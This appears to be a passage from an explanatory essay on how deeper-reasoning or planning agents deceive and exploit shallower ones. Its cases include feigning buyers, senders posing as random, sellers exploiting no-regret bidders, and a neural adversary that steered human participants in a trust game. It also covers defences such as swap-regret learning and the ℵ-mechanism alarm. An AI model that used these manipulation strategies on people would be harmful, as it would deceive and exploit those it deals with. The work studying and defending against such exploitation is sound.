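An agent's beliefs about a counterparty's beliefs about its own beliefs could nest forever, and no program could finish computing them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore start with a level-0 agent, which has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about agents up to level 1, and so on.

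To simulate a counterparty, an agent needs a complete copy of the counterparty's reasoning. A level-1 agent has such a copy of a level-0 agent. If the level-0 agent tried to simulate the level-1 agent, its copy would have to include a copy of the level-0 agent, and it would then be reasoning at level 2. It could reach level 2 with enough computing power, but it still couldn't simulate a level-3 counterparty. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi trace the general difficulty to self-reference, since an agent that could predict every opponent would have to predict opponents who are predicting it. They compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to the halting problem, in which no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

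Each extra level of reasoning multiplies the computation required. With M candidate models at every level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M^l single-agent planning problems. Ten candidates and three levels make about a thousand problems, and even one of them can be intractable if the game is long. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the work of tracking beliefs by following a random sample of them, but it does not reduce the number of plans the agent has to compare.

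The shallower agent can be deceived even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly to every type of opponent it considers possible. It gives the deeper agent's true type a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise that. Alon, Barnby and colleagues conclude that shallower agents are "doomed to be manipulated". That seems too strong, because the deeper agent also needs a reason to deceive, and it must gain more from the false belief than it loses by creating it.

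### A buyer who feigns a preference

The fruit market in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, by Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), shows both the method and its drawbacks. A buyer walks to one of two stalls, takes an apple or an orange, and eats it. The seller sees his choice and knows how far away each stall was, but not how much he likes each fruit. She then sets a price for each fruit, and he must buy one of them.

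Each fruit has a value r to the buyer, a walking distance d and a later price m. The buyer gets r − d from the first fruit and r − m from the second, and the seller gets m. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The buyer and seller play only once.

Alon and colleagues assign level −1 to a buyer who does not model the seller. A player at each higher level models the other player at the level just below, so sellers have even levels and buyers have odd ones.

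**The naive buyer (level −1)** takes whichever fruit gives him more at that moment. Because the values and the distances each add up to 10, he prefers the apple when its value to him exceeds its distance. He sometimes makes mistakes, but less often when one option is much better.

His choice gives away something about his preferences, and *mutual information* measures how much. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another:

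I(r; a) = H(a) − H(a | r)

where a is his choice and H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose for simplicity that he makes no mistakes and that every apple value from 0 to 10 is equally likely. If both stalls are 5 steps away, his choice reveals whether he values an apple above or below 5, which is 1 bit. If the apples are 1 step away and the oranges 9, he takes the apple nine times in ten, and his choice reveals 0.47 bits on average. The paper's simulations, which include mistakes, have the same shape. The naive buyer's choice is most informative when the stalls are about equally far away.

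**The inferring seller (level 0)** uses the buyer's choice to estimate how much he values an item. If he walked 8 steps for an apple, he probably values it at 8 or more, so she charges just under 8, which he will almost certainly pay.

**The feigning buyer (level 1)** runs the seller's inference in his head for each fruit he might take first, then picks the one with the better total. Suppose he values an apple at 7 and an orange at 3, and reaching them costs 6.5 and 3.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the seller always charge 6 for the fruit he took first and 4 for the other. (In the paper her prices also depend on the distances.)

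| | Takes apple first | Takes orange first |
|---|---|---|
| First fruit, less the walk | 7 − 6.5 = 0.5 | 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 |
| Later buys an apple | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The buyer gives up 1 in the first stage and saves 2 on the later apple, for a net gain of 1. The seller loses 2, half of which is used up by the buyer's detour. If both stalls are 5 away, taking the orange first yields −2 + 3 = 1 and taking the apple first yields 2 + 1 = 3, so he does better to be honest. In general, the feint reduces his first-stage payoff by 2(r − d), where r and d are the value and distance of the fruit he prefers. With a saving of 2, it is worthwhile only if r − d is less than 1.

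The buyer has deceived the seller under the causal definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, even though he told no lie. He took the orange to change her prices, and would have taken the apple if her prices had been fixed. Alon and colleagues programmed him only to maximise his own payoff, whereas earlier researchers had given agents an extra reward for keeping their choices uninformative. He deceives the seller because he has a model of her and his interests conflict with hers.

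In the simulations, the feigning buyer has a higher threshold for walking to the farther fruit than the seller expects. When the apples are 7 steps away, he chooses an apple more than half the time only if he values it above about 7.5, whereas the seller expects the threshold to be 7. When the stalls are equally far away and he values an apple at 6, he takes each fruit about half the time, although the seller would expect him to take the apple almost every time.

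When one stall is very close, the buyer who reasons a step deeper takes the nearer fruit whichever he prefers. In the earlier example, the apples are 1 step away and the oranges 9. A naive buyer would walk to the oranges only if he valued an orange above 9, so the seller could charge nearly 9 for the next one. Taking an apple suggests only that the buyer values apples above 1. Since an orange can't be worth more than 10, the deeper-reasoning buyer never loses more than 2 by hiding his preference this way, and he can save considerably more. The mutual information between his preference and his choice is then zero, compared with 0.47 bits for the error-free naive buyer. The simulations also show a large drop in mutual information when one fruit is close.

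**The sceptical seller (level 2)** applies Bayes' rule using the feigning buyer's behaviour instead of the naive buyer's. When he takes an apple from a very close stall, she learns nothing, because he would have done so whatever his preference, and she prices the two fruits as if she had not seen his choice. As the apples get farther away, she raises their price, but by less than the increase in distance. Once they are farther than the oranges, she takes an apple choice as strong evidence that he prefers apples, because a buyer who wanted to feign would have taken an orange.

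Alon and colleagues measure the seller's scepticism by how far her beliefs move after she sees the choice, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when beliefs don't change. For the sceptical seller, it falls to zero when one fruit is very close, while the inferring seller adjusts her beliefs after every choice.

**The answering buyer (level 3)** plans around the seller's scepticism, but he can't disguise his preferences much further than the feigning buyer can. He mostly behaves like the feigning buyer, because the sceptical seller would otherwise charge him heavily for the fruit he prefers. He can still use small tricks when the stalls are about equally far away, and at some distances his choices reveal slightly less than the feigning buyer's.

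Low mutual information shows that a choice hides something, but not that it deceives the seller. A buyer who tossed a coin at the first stage would reveal nothing, and a seller who knew about the coin would have no false belief. Alon and colleagues therefore also compare how the buyer behaves with how the seller thinks he behaves. The discrepancy is large when the inferring seller faces the feigning buyer, and much smaller when the sceptical seller faces the answering buyer. In this market, the first step of extra depth produces most of the deception. The paper doesn't report average earnings for each pairing, so it's unclear how much the seller gains from being sceptical.

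If the seller could observe the buyer's preferences, she would not need to infer them from his first choice and he would have no reason to disguise them, as the theorem of Ward and colleagues implies. When she cannot observe them, she has to know how deeply he reasons to infer them from that choice.

### A sender who passes for random

The seller in the fruit market makes only one inference, whereas the receiver in the ultimatum game from the 2024 paper by Alon and colleagues has 12 rounds to learn about the sender. The sender, which reasons a step deeper, still fools it. In each round, the sender gets 1 unit and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the unit that way. If it refuses, neither gets anything.

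The receiver reasons at level 0 and thinks it faces one of three simple senders. One makes offers at random. The other two each have a threshold, 0.1 or 0.5, which is the least they want to keep for themselves. A threshold sender starts with an offer near zero and raises it after each refusal until it would keep only its threshold. The receiver's best response to a threshold sender is to refuse low offers so that the sender raises them. A random sender's next offer doesn't depend on the receiver's answer, so the best response is to accept everything.

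The actual sender has one of the two thresholds but reasons at level 1. It can simulate what the receiver will conclude from any offer, and it wants the receiver to stop refusing. It therefore poses as a random sender by opening with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make, and then cuts its offers sharply.

The model's payoffs show why this works. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. A threshold sender prefers low offers but sometimes makes mistakes, and with the paper's setting for mistakes it offers x with probability proportional to e^(−10x). Suppose the deceiver opens with 0.5 and then offers 0.2 in every remaining round, that the receiver accepts each time, and that a threshold sender would never offer more than the receiver has already accepted. (The offers are an illustration.)

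| Offer | Probability from a random sender | Probability from a threshold sender |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in round 1 | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 in round 2 | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| 0.2 in each later round | 9.1% | 9.0% |

If the receiver starts by giving each of the three types a probability of one third, its probability of a random sender after the opening offer is

0.091 / (0.091 + 0.004 + 0.004) ≈ 0.91

The probability stays just above 0.9 for the rest of the game, despite the later low offers, because an offer of 0.2 is about as likely from a random sender as from a threshold sender. The sender has to make the expensive opening offer only once.

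The sender can exploit the disguise only to a limited extent. A threshold sender would offer 0.1 in the second round with a probability of 23 per cent, so each offer of 0.1 weakens the disguise. After three such offers, the probability that the sender is random would fall to about a third.

In this example the receiver expects about 0.5 a round, or 6 in total, and gets 2.7. The sender keeps 9.3, which is 55 per cent more than the receiver expected. In the paper's simulations, the sender keeps on average about 40 per cent more than the receiver expects if its threshold is 0.1 and about 70 per cent more if its threshold is 0.5. The receiver believes throughout that the sender is random. These percentages use the receiver's mistaken expectation as the baseline, so they don't measure how much the disguise adds to the sender's earnings.

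A random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of 12 offers, including one that looks nothing like chance. But it would make eleven offers of 0.2 or less in a row only about once in 1.6 million games. Bayes' rule does not account for how unlikely this is, because it only compares the candidate explanations with one another. The receiver therefore settles on the least bad explanation without checking whether it is a good one. Anomaly detection can add that check without a deeper model of the sender.

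The sender poses as random to exploit the receiver's attempt to infer what type of sender it faces, so a more diligent receiver is no safer. A receiver that ignored the evidence and always refused offers below 0.4 would make the disguise pointless, but it would do worse against a sender that really was random. The disguise also hides that the sender has any intention at all. The receiver's only bargaining power is the threat to refuse, and it gives that up once it believes the sender won't respond to it.

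### Disguises that a deeper player can read

Alon and colleagues also test a zero-sum game adapted from an example by Zamir. Nature picks one of two payoff tables, which stays the same for 12 rounds. In each round, one player chooses a row and the other a column, and the column player pays the row player the amount in the chosen cell. The row player may know which table is in use, but the column player never does. Neither sees any payoffs until the end.

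| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A naive row player who knows the game treats all three columns as equally likely. The top row is then worth 2 on average in Game 1 and the bottom row only 0.67, and in Game 2 these values are swapped. So a column player who sees "top" concludes that it is Game 1 and chooses Middle, where it loses nothing. A row player who reasons one level deeper exploits this by starting with the bottom row in Game 1. The column player concludes that it is Game 2 and chooses Left, and the row player wins 4. In the simulations, the difference between the two sides' payoffs averaged 7.

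A column player who reasons one level deeper than the row player expects this trick. When it sees the bottom row, it infers Game 1 and chooses Right, which earns it 2. The row player's model doesn't include an opponent who would do that, so it attributes the choice to random error and continues as before.

Extra depth therefore keeps helping in this game, whereas it soon stops helping in the fruit market. The reason seems to be that the bluffing row player chooses the bottom row in one game and the top row in the other, so anyone who expects the bluff can tell from the row which game is the true one. A buyer who always takes the near fruit does so whatever he prefers, so the seller learns nothing about his preferences from his choice and can only disregard it.

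### How much rests on the assumptions

The receiver in the ultimatum game fails partly because it considers only three types. Suppose it also gave a probability of 1 per cent to a simple script that opens at 0.5, then offers 0.2, and offers more only after a refusal. The script matches the deceiver's offers exactly, so its probability would rise to about 77 per cent after the second offer and 97 per cent after the third. The receiver would then have good reason to refuse, and it would need no extra depth of reasoning, because Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework allows mechanical models of this kind alongside reasoning ones. A deeper sender who knew that the receiver was considering the script would choose a different pattern, so considering more types makes deception harder but does not rule it out. In practice, a shallower agent's vulnerability may depend as much on the variety of counterparties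 it considers as on its depth.

The deceivers' task is also easy because they know their victims almost perfectly. The feigning buyer knows how the seller calculates, what she believed at the start and that she thinks he is naive. Suppose instead that she ignores his first choice and charges 5 for each fruit. In the example with costs of 6.5 and 3.5, taking the apple first then yields 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and taking the orange first yields −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. The feint gains him 1 against a seller who draws inferences from his first choice and loses him 1 against a seller who ignores it, so he should try it only if he thinks the first kind is more likely, which real bargainers seldom know about a stranger.

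Each agent in Alon and colleagues' simulations is certain that its counterparty reasons exactly one level below it, whereas Crawford's sophisticated players allow for a mixture. This certainty can hurt the deeper agent too, because a sceptical seller who meets a naive buyer disregards honest information. Agents that reason too deeply can also become suspicious of merely random behaviour, as Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) found in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon summarises this line of research and names two open problems: how an agent gets the right model of its counterparty, and how it matches its depth of reasoning to the counterparty and the situation.

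All these results come from simulated agents following rules their designers wrote. Alon and colleagues leave open how closely people or animals resemble these agents. They cite an estimate by Camerer and colleagues that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average, which would make the first feint plausible for people and the higher levels rare. People may also not reason at a fixed level. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* argues that tests which assign people a static strategy may miss how they adjust to another player who keeps changing. Deceivers don't necessarily need to model their victim's beliefs, since with enough practice they can learn by trial and error which moves bring concessions.

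## Exploiting a counterparty that learns from experience

Some buyers do not reason about the seller. They try different bids, keep track of what each one earns and repeat the ones that have done well. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of advertisers on Bing whose bidding largely fitted this description. A seller who plans ahead can exploit such a buyer without telling him anything false. She also doesn't need to simulate his beliefs about her, because he may not have any.

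### No-regret and mean-based learners

Suppose a learner chooses among the same options in each of T rounds. Write r(i, t) for what option i would pay in round t, and i_t for the option he actually chooses. His *regret* is

R = max_i Σ r(i, t) − Σ r(i_t, t)

with both sums running over all the rounds. It measures how much more he would have earned by sticking to the best single option throughout. A *no-regret* learner is one whose expected regret grows more slowly than T, so that his average regret per round goes to zero, whatever the other side does.

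Zero regret gives the buyer only limited protection, because it measures his results against those of someone who never changes options. He can have zero regret even if he would have done better by buying early and then stopping.

A *mean-based* learner tracks the total payoff each option would have produced so far and favours the option with the highest total, which also has the highest average. If one option's total is more than γT below another's, where T is the number of rounds, the learner chooses it with probability at most γ, a small number that goes to zero as T grows. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which chooses each option with probability proportional to a weight that grows exponentially with the option's total.

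### Free at first, then expensive

In the model of Braverman and colleagues, a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer. In their main example, the item is worth 1/4 to him in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. He knows the value before he bids, but the seller doesn't. If he buys whenever the price is no higher than his value, he buys every time at a fixed price of 1/4, half the time at 1/2 and a quarter of the time at 1, so each price earns the seller an average of 1/4 a round. Over 1,200 rounds she earns 300 from items worth a total of 600 to him. In a single round against a fully rational buyer, no other way of selling would earn her more than the best fixed price.

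Over many rounds, a seller can earn more against a mean-based buyer. In each round, he can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item at a price she chooses. She charges nothing for the first 600 rounds and 1 for the last 600. For each value he could place on the item, the buyer tallies what bidding 1 would have earned if he had held that value in every round.

| Value | Tally after 600 rounds | Change per round after that | When he stops bidding 1 |
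|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | +150 | −3/4 | After round 800 |
| 1/2 | +300 | −1/2 | Never, since the tally reaches zero only at the end |
| 1 | +600 | 0 | Never |

From round 601 to round 800 the buyer always buys, and the seller collects 200. In the last 400 rounds he buys half the time, and she collects another 200, for a total of 400 instead of 300. When the item is worth 1/2 to him, he overpays through the whole second half and still has no regret, because he breaks even and would also have earned zero by never bidding.

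The seller can take nearly everything by offering more options. Suppose she divides the game into twelve spells of 100 rounds and offers twelve ways to bid. The first gets him the item free in the first spell and costs 1 from then on. Each of the others gets him nothing until its own spell, when it is free, and costs 1 afterwards. (In the paper, each free spell is shorter than the one before.)

In the rounds when the item is worth 1/4, the first option's tally is 25 after the first spell. It then falls by 3/4 a round while the second option's tally rises by 1/4, so the second overtakes it after 25 rounds. Until then, the buyer pays 1 for an item he could have had free. He takes the free option for the other 75 rounds, and the same thing happens in every later spell. He therefore pays an average of 1/4 a round, which is what the item is worth to him. With a value of 1/2 he switches after 50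 rounds, and with a value of 1 after all 100. After the first spell, the seller collects the buyer's full value, or 550 out of 600. In a long enough game, she can get as close to 600 as she likes by using more, shorter spells.

The feigning buyer in the fruit market had to know how the seller there calculated and what she believed, but this seller needs to know only that the buyer is mean-based. The same plan works for any distribution of values, and she can choose it before the first round.

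Both plans rely on the buyer bidding more than the item is worth to him. He might refuse to, since this never helps in ordinary auction formats. Braverman and colleagues show that even then the seller can beat the fixed price by lowering her minimum bid over time. Suppose she always charges what he bids, and accepts only bids of at least 1/2 for the first 400 rounds, then bids of at least 1/4 for the remaining 800. When the item is worth 1 to him, bidding 1/2 is ahead of bidding 1/4 by 200 in total payoff at round 400. Bidding 1/4 then gains only 1/4 per round, so it takes all 800 remaining rounds to catch up. He therefore keeps paying 1/2 to the end, although she would have accepted 1/4.

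| Seller's plan | Her revenue | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/4 | 300 | 300 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 300 | 150 |
| Fixed price of 1 | 300 | 0 |
| Minimum bid falls from 1/2 to 1/4 | 350 | 200 |
| Free for 600 rounds, then 1 | 400 | 150 |
| Twelve staggered options | 550 | 50 |

How much the buyer loses depends on what the seller would otherwise have done. The plan with 600 free rounds leaves the buyer as well off as he would be under a fixed price of 1/2, and better off than under a fixed price of 1. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer can ever gain by being exploitable.

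According to the paper, only someone who knows the seller's plan would find it obvious that the buyer should stop overpaying. A buyer who sees a high price after 600 free rounds can't tell whether it is an anomaly or the new norm.

### A learning rule that blocks the lure

Braverman and colleagues also construct a no-regret rule for the buyer that holds the seller to roughly the best fixed-price revenue. For each value the item could have to him, the buyer tallies what each possible bid would have earned, and also what he would have earned by bidding as he does when the item is worth less to him. In the plan with 600 free rounds, the buyer stops buying at round 800 when his value is 1/4. If he did the same when his value is 1/2, he would earn 300 in the free rounds and lose 100 afterwards, so he would finish with 200 instead of zero.

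The proof relies on the buyer having no regret about failing to act as though his value were lower, which means he would not gain by reporting a lower value in an auction that asked for his value. His average purchases and payments therefore satisfy the constraints of a truthful auction, and no truthful auction earns more from a single buyer than the best fixed price. The result extends to several competing bidders if they all use a version of the rule, with the best single-round auction replacing the fixed price as the upper limit on revenue.

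The rule protects the buyer from being misled, but not from a high price. In the example, the buyer still gains nothing if the seller charges 1 in every round.

### What a planner can guarantee in other games

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extend the analysis from auctions to other two-player games with finitely many actions and the same payoffs in every round. They call the player who plans ahead the optimizer. The benchmark is her *Stackelberg value*, the most she could get by publicly committing to a mixture of actions if the other player then chose its best response.

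Under mild assumptions, a player facing any no-regret learner can secure very nearly the value per round that she would get by committing in advance to her best mixed strategy. She plays that strategy, adjusted slightly so that the response she wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other response adds to his regret, so he can choose it only rarely.

The optimizer can sometimes get more against a mean-based learner. In the game below, adapted from the paper, each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first, then the learner's.

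| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If she commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Middle and she gets −2. Otherwise no column gives her more than zero on average, so her Stackelberg value is zero.

Suppose she plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner who always picks the action with the highest tally. He starts with Left, whose tally reaches 5 after 500 rounds, while Middle's falls to −500. Once she switches, Left's tally drops below zero after about five rounds, and Middle's climbs back to zero only in the last round. He therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds. She earns 2 in each of them and he earns nothing, so her total is about 990, or almost 1 a round over all 1,000 rounds. Middle would have earned him 1 in each of those 495 rounds, but its losses from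 the first half keep its tally too low.

He has no regret in the ordinary sense, since no single column would have earned him more than zero over the whole game. But he would have earned 495 more if he had played Middle in every round where he chose Right. *Swap regret* includes such gains by measuring how much more a learner could have earned by replacing each of his options, in all the rounds when he used it, with the single option that would have earned the most across those rounds.

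Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner with no swap regret, the optimizer can't get more than her Stackelberg value per round, apart from an amount that becomes negligible in a long game. If the learner has no swap regret, Right must have been about his best response to her average play in the rounds where he chose it. She could therefore have had the same payoff in those rounds by committing to that average, and by definition no commitment earns her more than the Stackelberg value.

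Ordinary no-regret learning is enough if the learner has only two options or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Sales don't meet the second condition, because a trade can benefit both sides.

### Recent work on resisting manipulation

*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) reviews the results for two players and reports that the condition is nearly necessary as well as sufficient. It also describes a way to meet the condition. The learner forecasts the other player's next move and responds as well as he can to the forecast. The forecasts must be *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that in the rounds where he gave a move a 70 per cent chance, the other player made that move about 70 per cent of the time.

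Some simpler remedies do not work. A learner can still be exploited if he forgets old results faster so that he has low regret over every stretch of the game as well as over the whole. Fikioris and colleagues describe a game with three actions per player in which the optimizer earns 1/2 per round against one such learner, more than her Stackelberg value of 1/3. A learner whose choices are predictable also cannot be safe in every game. In matching pennies, an optimizer who can simulate him wins every round instead of half of them.

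The paper's own contribution concerns learners with a budget, such as advertisers. Money they spend today is not available tomorrow, and no rule can guarantee them low regret against every possible sequence of play. The paper constructs a rule that still limits the optimizer to roughly what she could get by committing in advance to at most two phases of play. The rule also has low regret whenever her mixed strategy stays the same for long enough.

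Protection is harder when several learners face the same optimizer. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers who use pricing algorithms on an online marketplace whose owner sets rules to take as much of their profit as possible. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may still gain by manipulating the sellers as a group, because their algorithms randomise independently. The sellers can prevent this with a coordinated set of algorithms, without knowing what the owner wants. But these algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the paper shows that no fast method exists for general games unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

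Computation limits the optimizer too. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that no efficient algorithm finds the optimizer's best plan in general games. This gives the learner only modest protection, since the plans above are simple and can harm the learner without being optimal. The learner may also have little reason to keep using the standard rules. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) reports an earlier finding that, in some games, another learning rule does at least as well as multiplicative weights against every kind of optimizer and better against some.

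### Steering people's choices

People don't follow a published algorithm, so an exploiter has to learn how they respond. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network on ordinary experimental data to predict people's choices. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by letting it play against that network, and tested it on new participants recruited online.

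In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to get participants to choose one particular square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that equal rewards might suggest. In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target heavily at first and then only occasionally. It placed the other square's rewards when the participant was unlikely to choose that square, so that few people saw them.

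An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's payoff, reached only 58 per cent against the model of human choice. People seem to have weaknesses that Q-learning doesn't share, so exploiting them well takes data about people.

The second task depended more on attention than on learning from rewards. Participants pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the trials. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues call the increase modest but notable in such a simple task.

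The third task, a trust game, is the closest to commerce. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary, as trustee, chose how much to repay. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously in the early rounds, cut repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 participants, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. A second version, tested on 155 people, was designed to equalize earnings and left a smaller gap between the two sides than random repayment did.

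These results show that a program can steer people, but not how it compares with a shrewd human trustee, because the baseline was random repayment. The two-square task also doesn't show that steering harmed anyone, because a participant who always chose the same square would have collected 25 rewards with either square.

### Whether this is deception

The seller and the adversary make no false statements. The early items really are free, and the smiley faces really do pay a cent.

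This is arguably deception because the stronger party makes the other's forecast wrong on purpose. The trustee repays generously at first so that the investor will expect the same later, while its training has led it towards eventually keeping the money. This fits the causal definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, which doesn't require the deceiver to say anything. The investor acts as though generous repayments will continue and would invest less if he could see that they won't. The trustee gives up money to create that expectation, which it would have no reason to do if the investment were certain anyway. The deception is a masquerade because the trustee acts as a cooperative partner would.

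The argument against calling this deception is that the victim draws the wrong conclusion himself. A shop that gives away samples has not promised to do so forever. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) studies a clearer case of deception, in which an attacker falsifies the payoffs that the learner observes. The attacker can make any no-regret learner choose a target option in almost every round, while the average change to the payoffs per round becomes negligible. The seller in the auction falsifies nothing. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) draws an even narrower line, separating even altered rewards from "deception through perceived states".

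One way to decide between the two views is to imagine that the stronger party publishes its plan in advance. The auction seller could do this because she can fix all her prices before the first round. A mean-based program's choices depend only on its tallies, so it would bid exactly as before and she would collect the same 400 or 550. Its losses therefore can't come from a false belief about her prices, and "exploitation" seems a better word than "deception". But an investor who had read the trustee's plan would presumably keep his money once the repayments were due to fall. His losses depend on not knowing the plan, so "deception" is the right word for what the trustee does.

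By the same test, the investor needs to know what the trustee intends. Learning that the trustee is a program would not tell him that, because the greedy and the fair trustee were both programs. The mean-based bidder can't use information about the seller's type or intention, so it needs a different learning rule. Avoiding swap regret over its bids would not be enough, because the bidder already has no swap regret under the plan with 600 free rounds. The rule that also keeps a tally for acting on a lower value would limit the seller to roughly the best fixed-price revenue, without needing to know her type or intention.

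## How a weaker agent can defend itself against tricks it cannot model

A bidder that learns by trial and error can limit its losses with a better learning rule. An agent that reasons about its counterparty's type needs different protection, because a deeper reasoner can exploit its inferences. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense that doesn't require the weaker agent to understand the trick. The paper's analogy is a thief who pushes a coin on a rod into a vending machine, takes a can and pulls the coin back out. A machine that checked its coins against the cans it had released would detect the theft without needing a model of the thief's method.

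In this framework, deception must meet four conditions. It benefits the deceiver at least as much as any other action would, it makes the victim think a wrong type is at least as likely as the true one, the false belief harms the victim, and the deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, so the victim can't see through it. This is narrower than Sobel's definition and the causal one, which both allow for harmless deception and deception between equals. The defence addresses the fourth condition with an alarm and the first with a response that removes the deceiver's gain.

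### Two tests for each known type

The receiver in the ultimatum game mistook a strategic sender for a random one because Bayes' rule only compares the available explanations with one another. The alarm, which Alon and colleagues call the ℵ-mechanism (pronounced "aleph"), tests each explanation separately. After every round, it checks, for each type of counterparty the agent can model, whether the counterparty's moves look typical of that type and whether the agent's total reward is in the range that type would produce.

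The simplest typicality test compares frequencies. Write F(a) for how often a type should choose action a, and F̂(a) for how often the counterparty has chosen it. The type passes if, for every action,

|F̂(a) − F(a)| ≤ δ F(a)

where δ sets how much deviation the test allows. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers 9 per cent of the time, so a sender that offers 0.2 in eleven rounds out of twelve fails easily. But a sender that really is random would probably fail too. It makes all 11 offers within 12 rounds only about once in 1,200 games, and an offer that never appears deviates from its expected frequency by 100 per cent. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ change with the length of the game.

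Comparing frequencies also makes sense only if each move is independent of the earlier ones. A threshold sender raises its offer after a refusal, so the order of its offers matters. For such cases, the agent uses gzip, a common file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive data more than varied data. For each type, the agent

1. simulates 200 sequences of moves that the type might have made so far,
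2. compresses each one and records how much it shrinks,
3. compresses the actual sequence, and
4. rules the type out if the result is below the δ percentile of the simulated ones or above the 1 − δ percentile.

With δ at 0.1, the actual sequence has to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and with δ at 0.3, between the 30th and 70th. A larger δ therefore makes this version stricter, although it makes the frequency version more lenient.

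The reward test works the same way. The agent simulates the total reward it would have earned from each type, and rules the type out if its actual total is below the ω percentile or above the 1 − ω percentile. Suppose again that the deceiver offers 0.5 and then 0.2 in every later round, that the receiver accepts each time, and that ω is 0.1. (The limits below are calculated from the exact odds, which 200 simulations would only approximate.)

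| Round | Receiver's total so far | Lowest total accepted as coming from a random sender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The two threshold types fail in round 1, because the test also has an upper limit. A threshold sender opens with more than 0.2 only about 5 per cent of the time, so an opening offer of 0.5 is too generous for it. The offer that creates the disguise therefore leaves the receiver with only the random type to rule out, and that type fails in round 4.

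The framework assumes that a counterparty can't change its type during the game, so a type that fails either test in any round stays ruled out, even if the deceiver is generous later.

### What the agent does when no type is left

Once every type has failed, the agent knows that its counterparty is outside its model, so its beliefs about that counterparty are no longer a useful guide. It switches to what Alon and colleagues call an out-of-belief policy. In a zero-sum game, this policy is minimax, choosing the move whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In a game where both sides can gain, minimax would forgo the benefits of cooperation, so the agent uses a *grim trigger* instead, refusing every further offer until the game ends.

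Alon and colleagues test minimax play in the game with two payoff tables and three columns. The agent they protect is the row player, whose bluff fails against a column player that reasons one step deeper. Without the alarm, the row player mistakes the other's choices for random error. With the alarm, the frequency test shows that no column player it can model would behave this way. (The reward test is no use here, because neither side sees any payoffs until the end.)

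The row player then chooses the row with the better worst case. In Game 1, the top row earns at least 0 and the bottom row can lose 2, so the row player plays the top row, which is also the honest choice. The column player's best response is Middle, and both sides earn 0, whereas the row player's bluff was losing it 2 a round.

The row player has this safe option because it knows which table is in use. A column player that doesn't know can lose an average of 2 a round in the worst case, whatever fixed mix of columns it uses. That is hardly safe, though it is better than the 4 it loses when it falls for the bluff.

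In the ultimatum game, both deceivers still posed as random senders, but the defence made them vary their offers so that the sequence didn't compress too well, and raise them enough to keep the receiver's total in range. In the illustrated runs with δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's income to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. The deceivers eventually set off the alarm anyway. With both settings at 0.3, the sender with a threshold of 0.1 did so after six rounds.

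It's not entirely clear which test is more responsible for setting off the alarm. The 2024 version of the paper attributes the alarm in one illustrated run to repeated offers, while the 2026 version attributes it to low reward. Across all the simulations, the reward test usually set off the alarm first, except when its limits were wide.

### Why the threat works on a deceiver that knows about it

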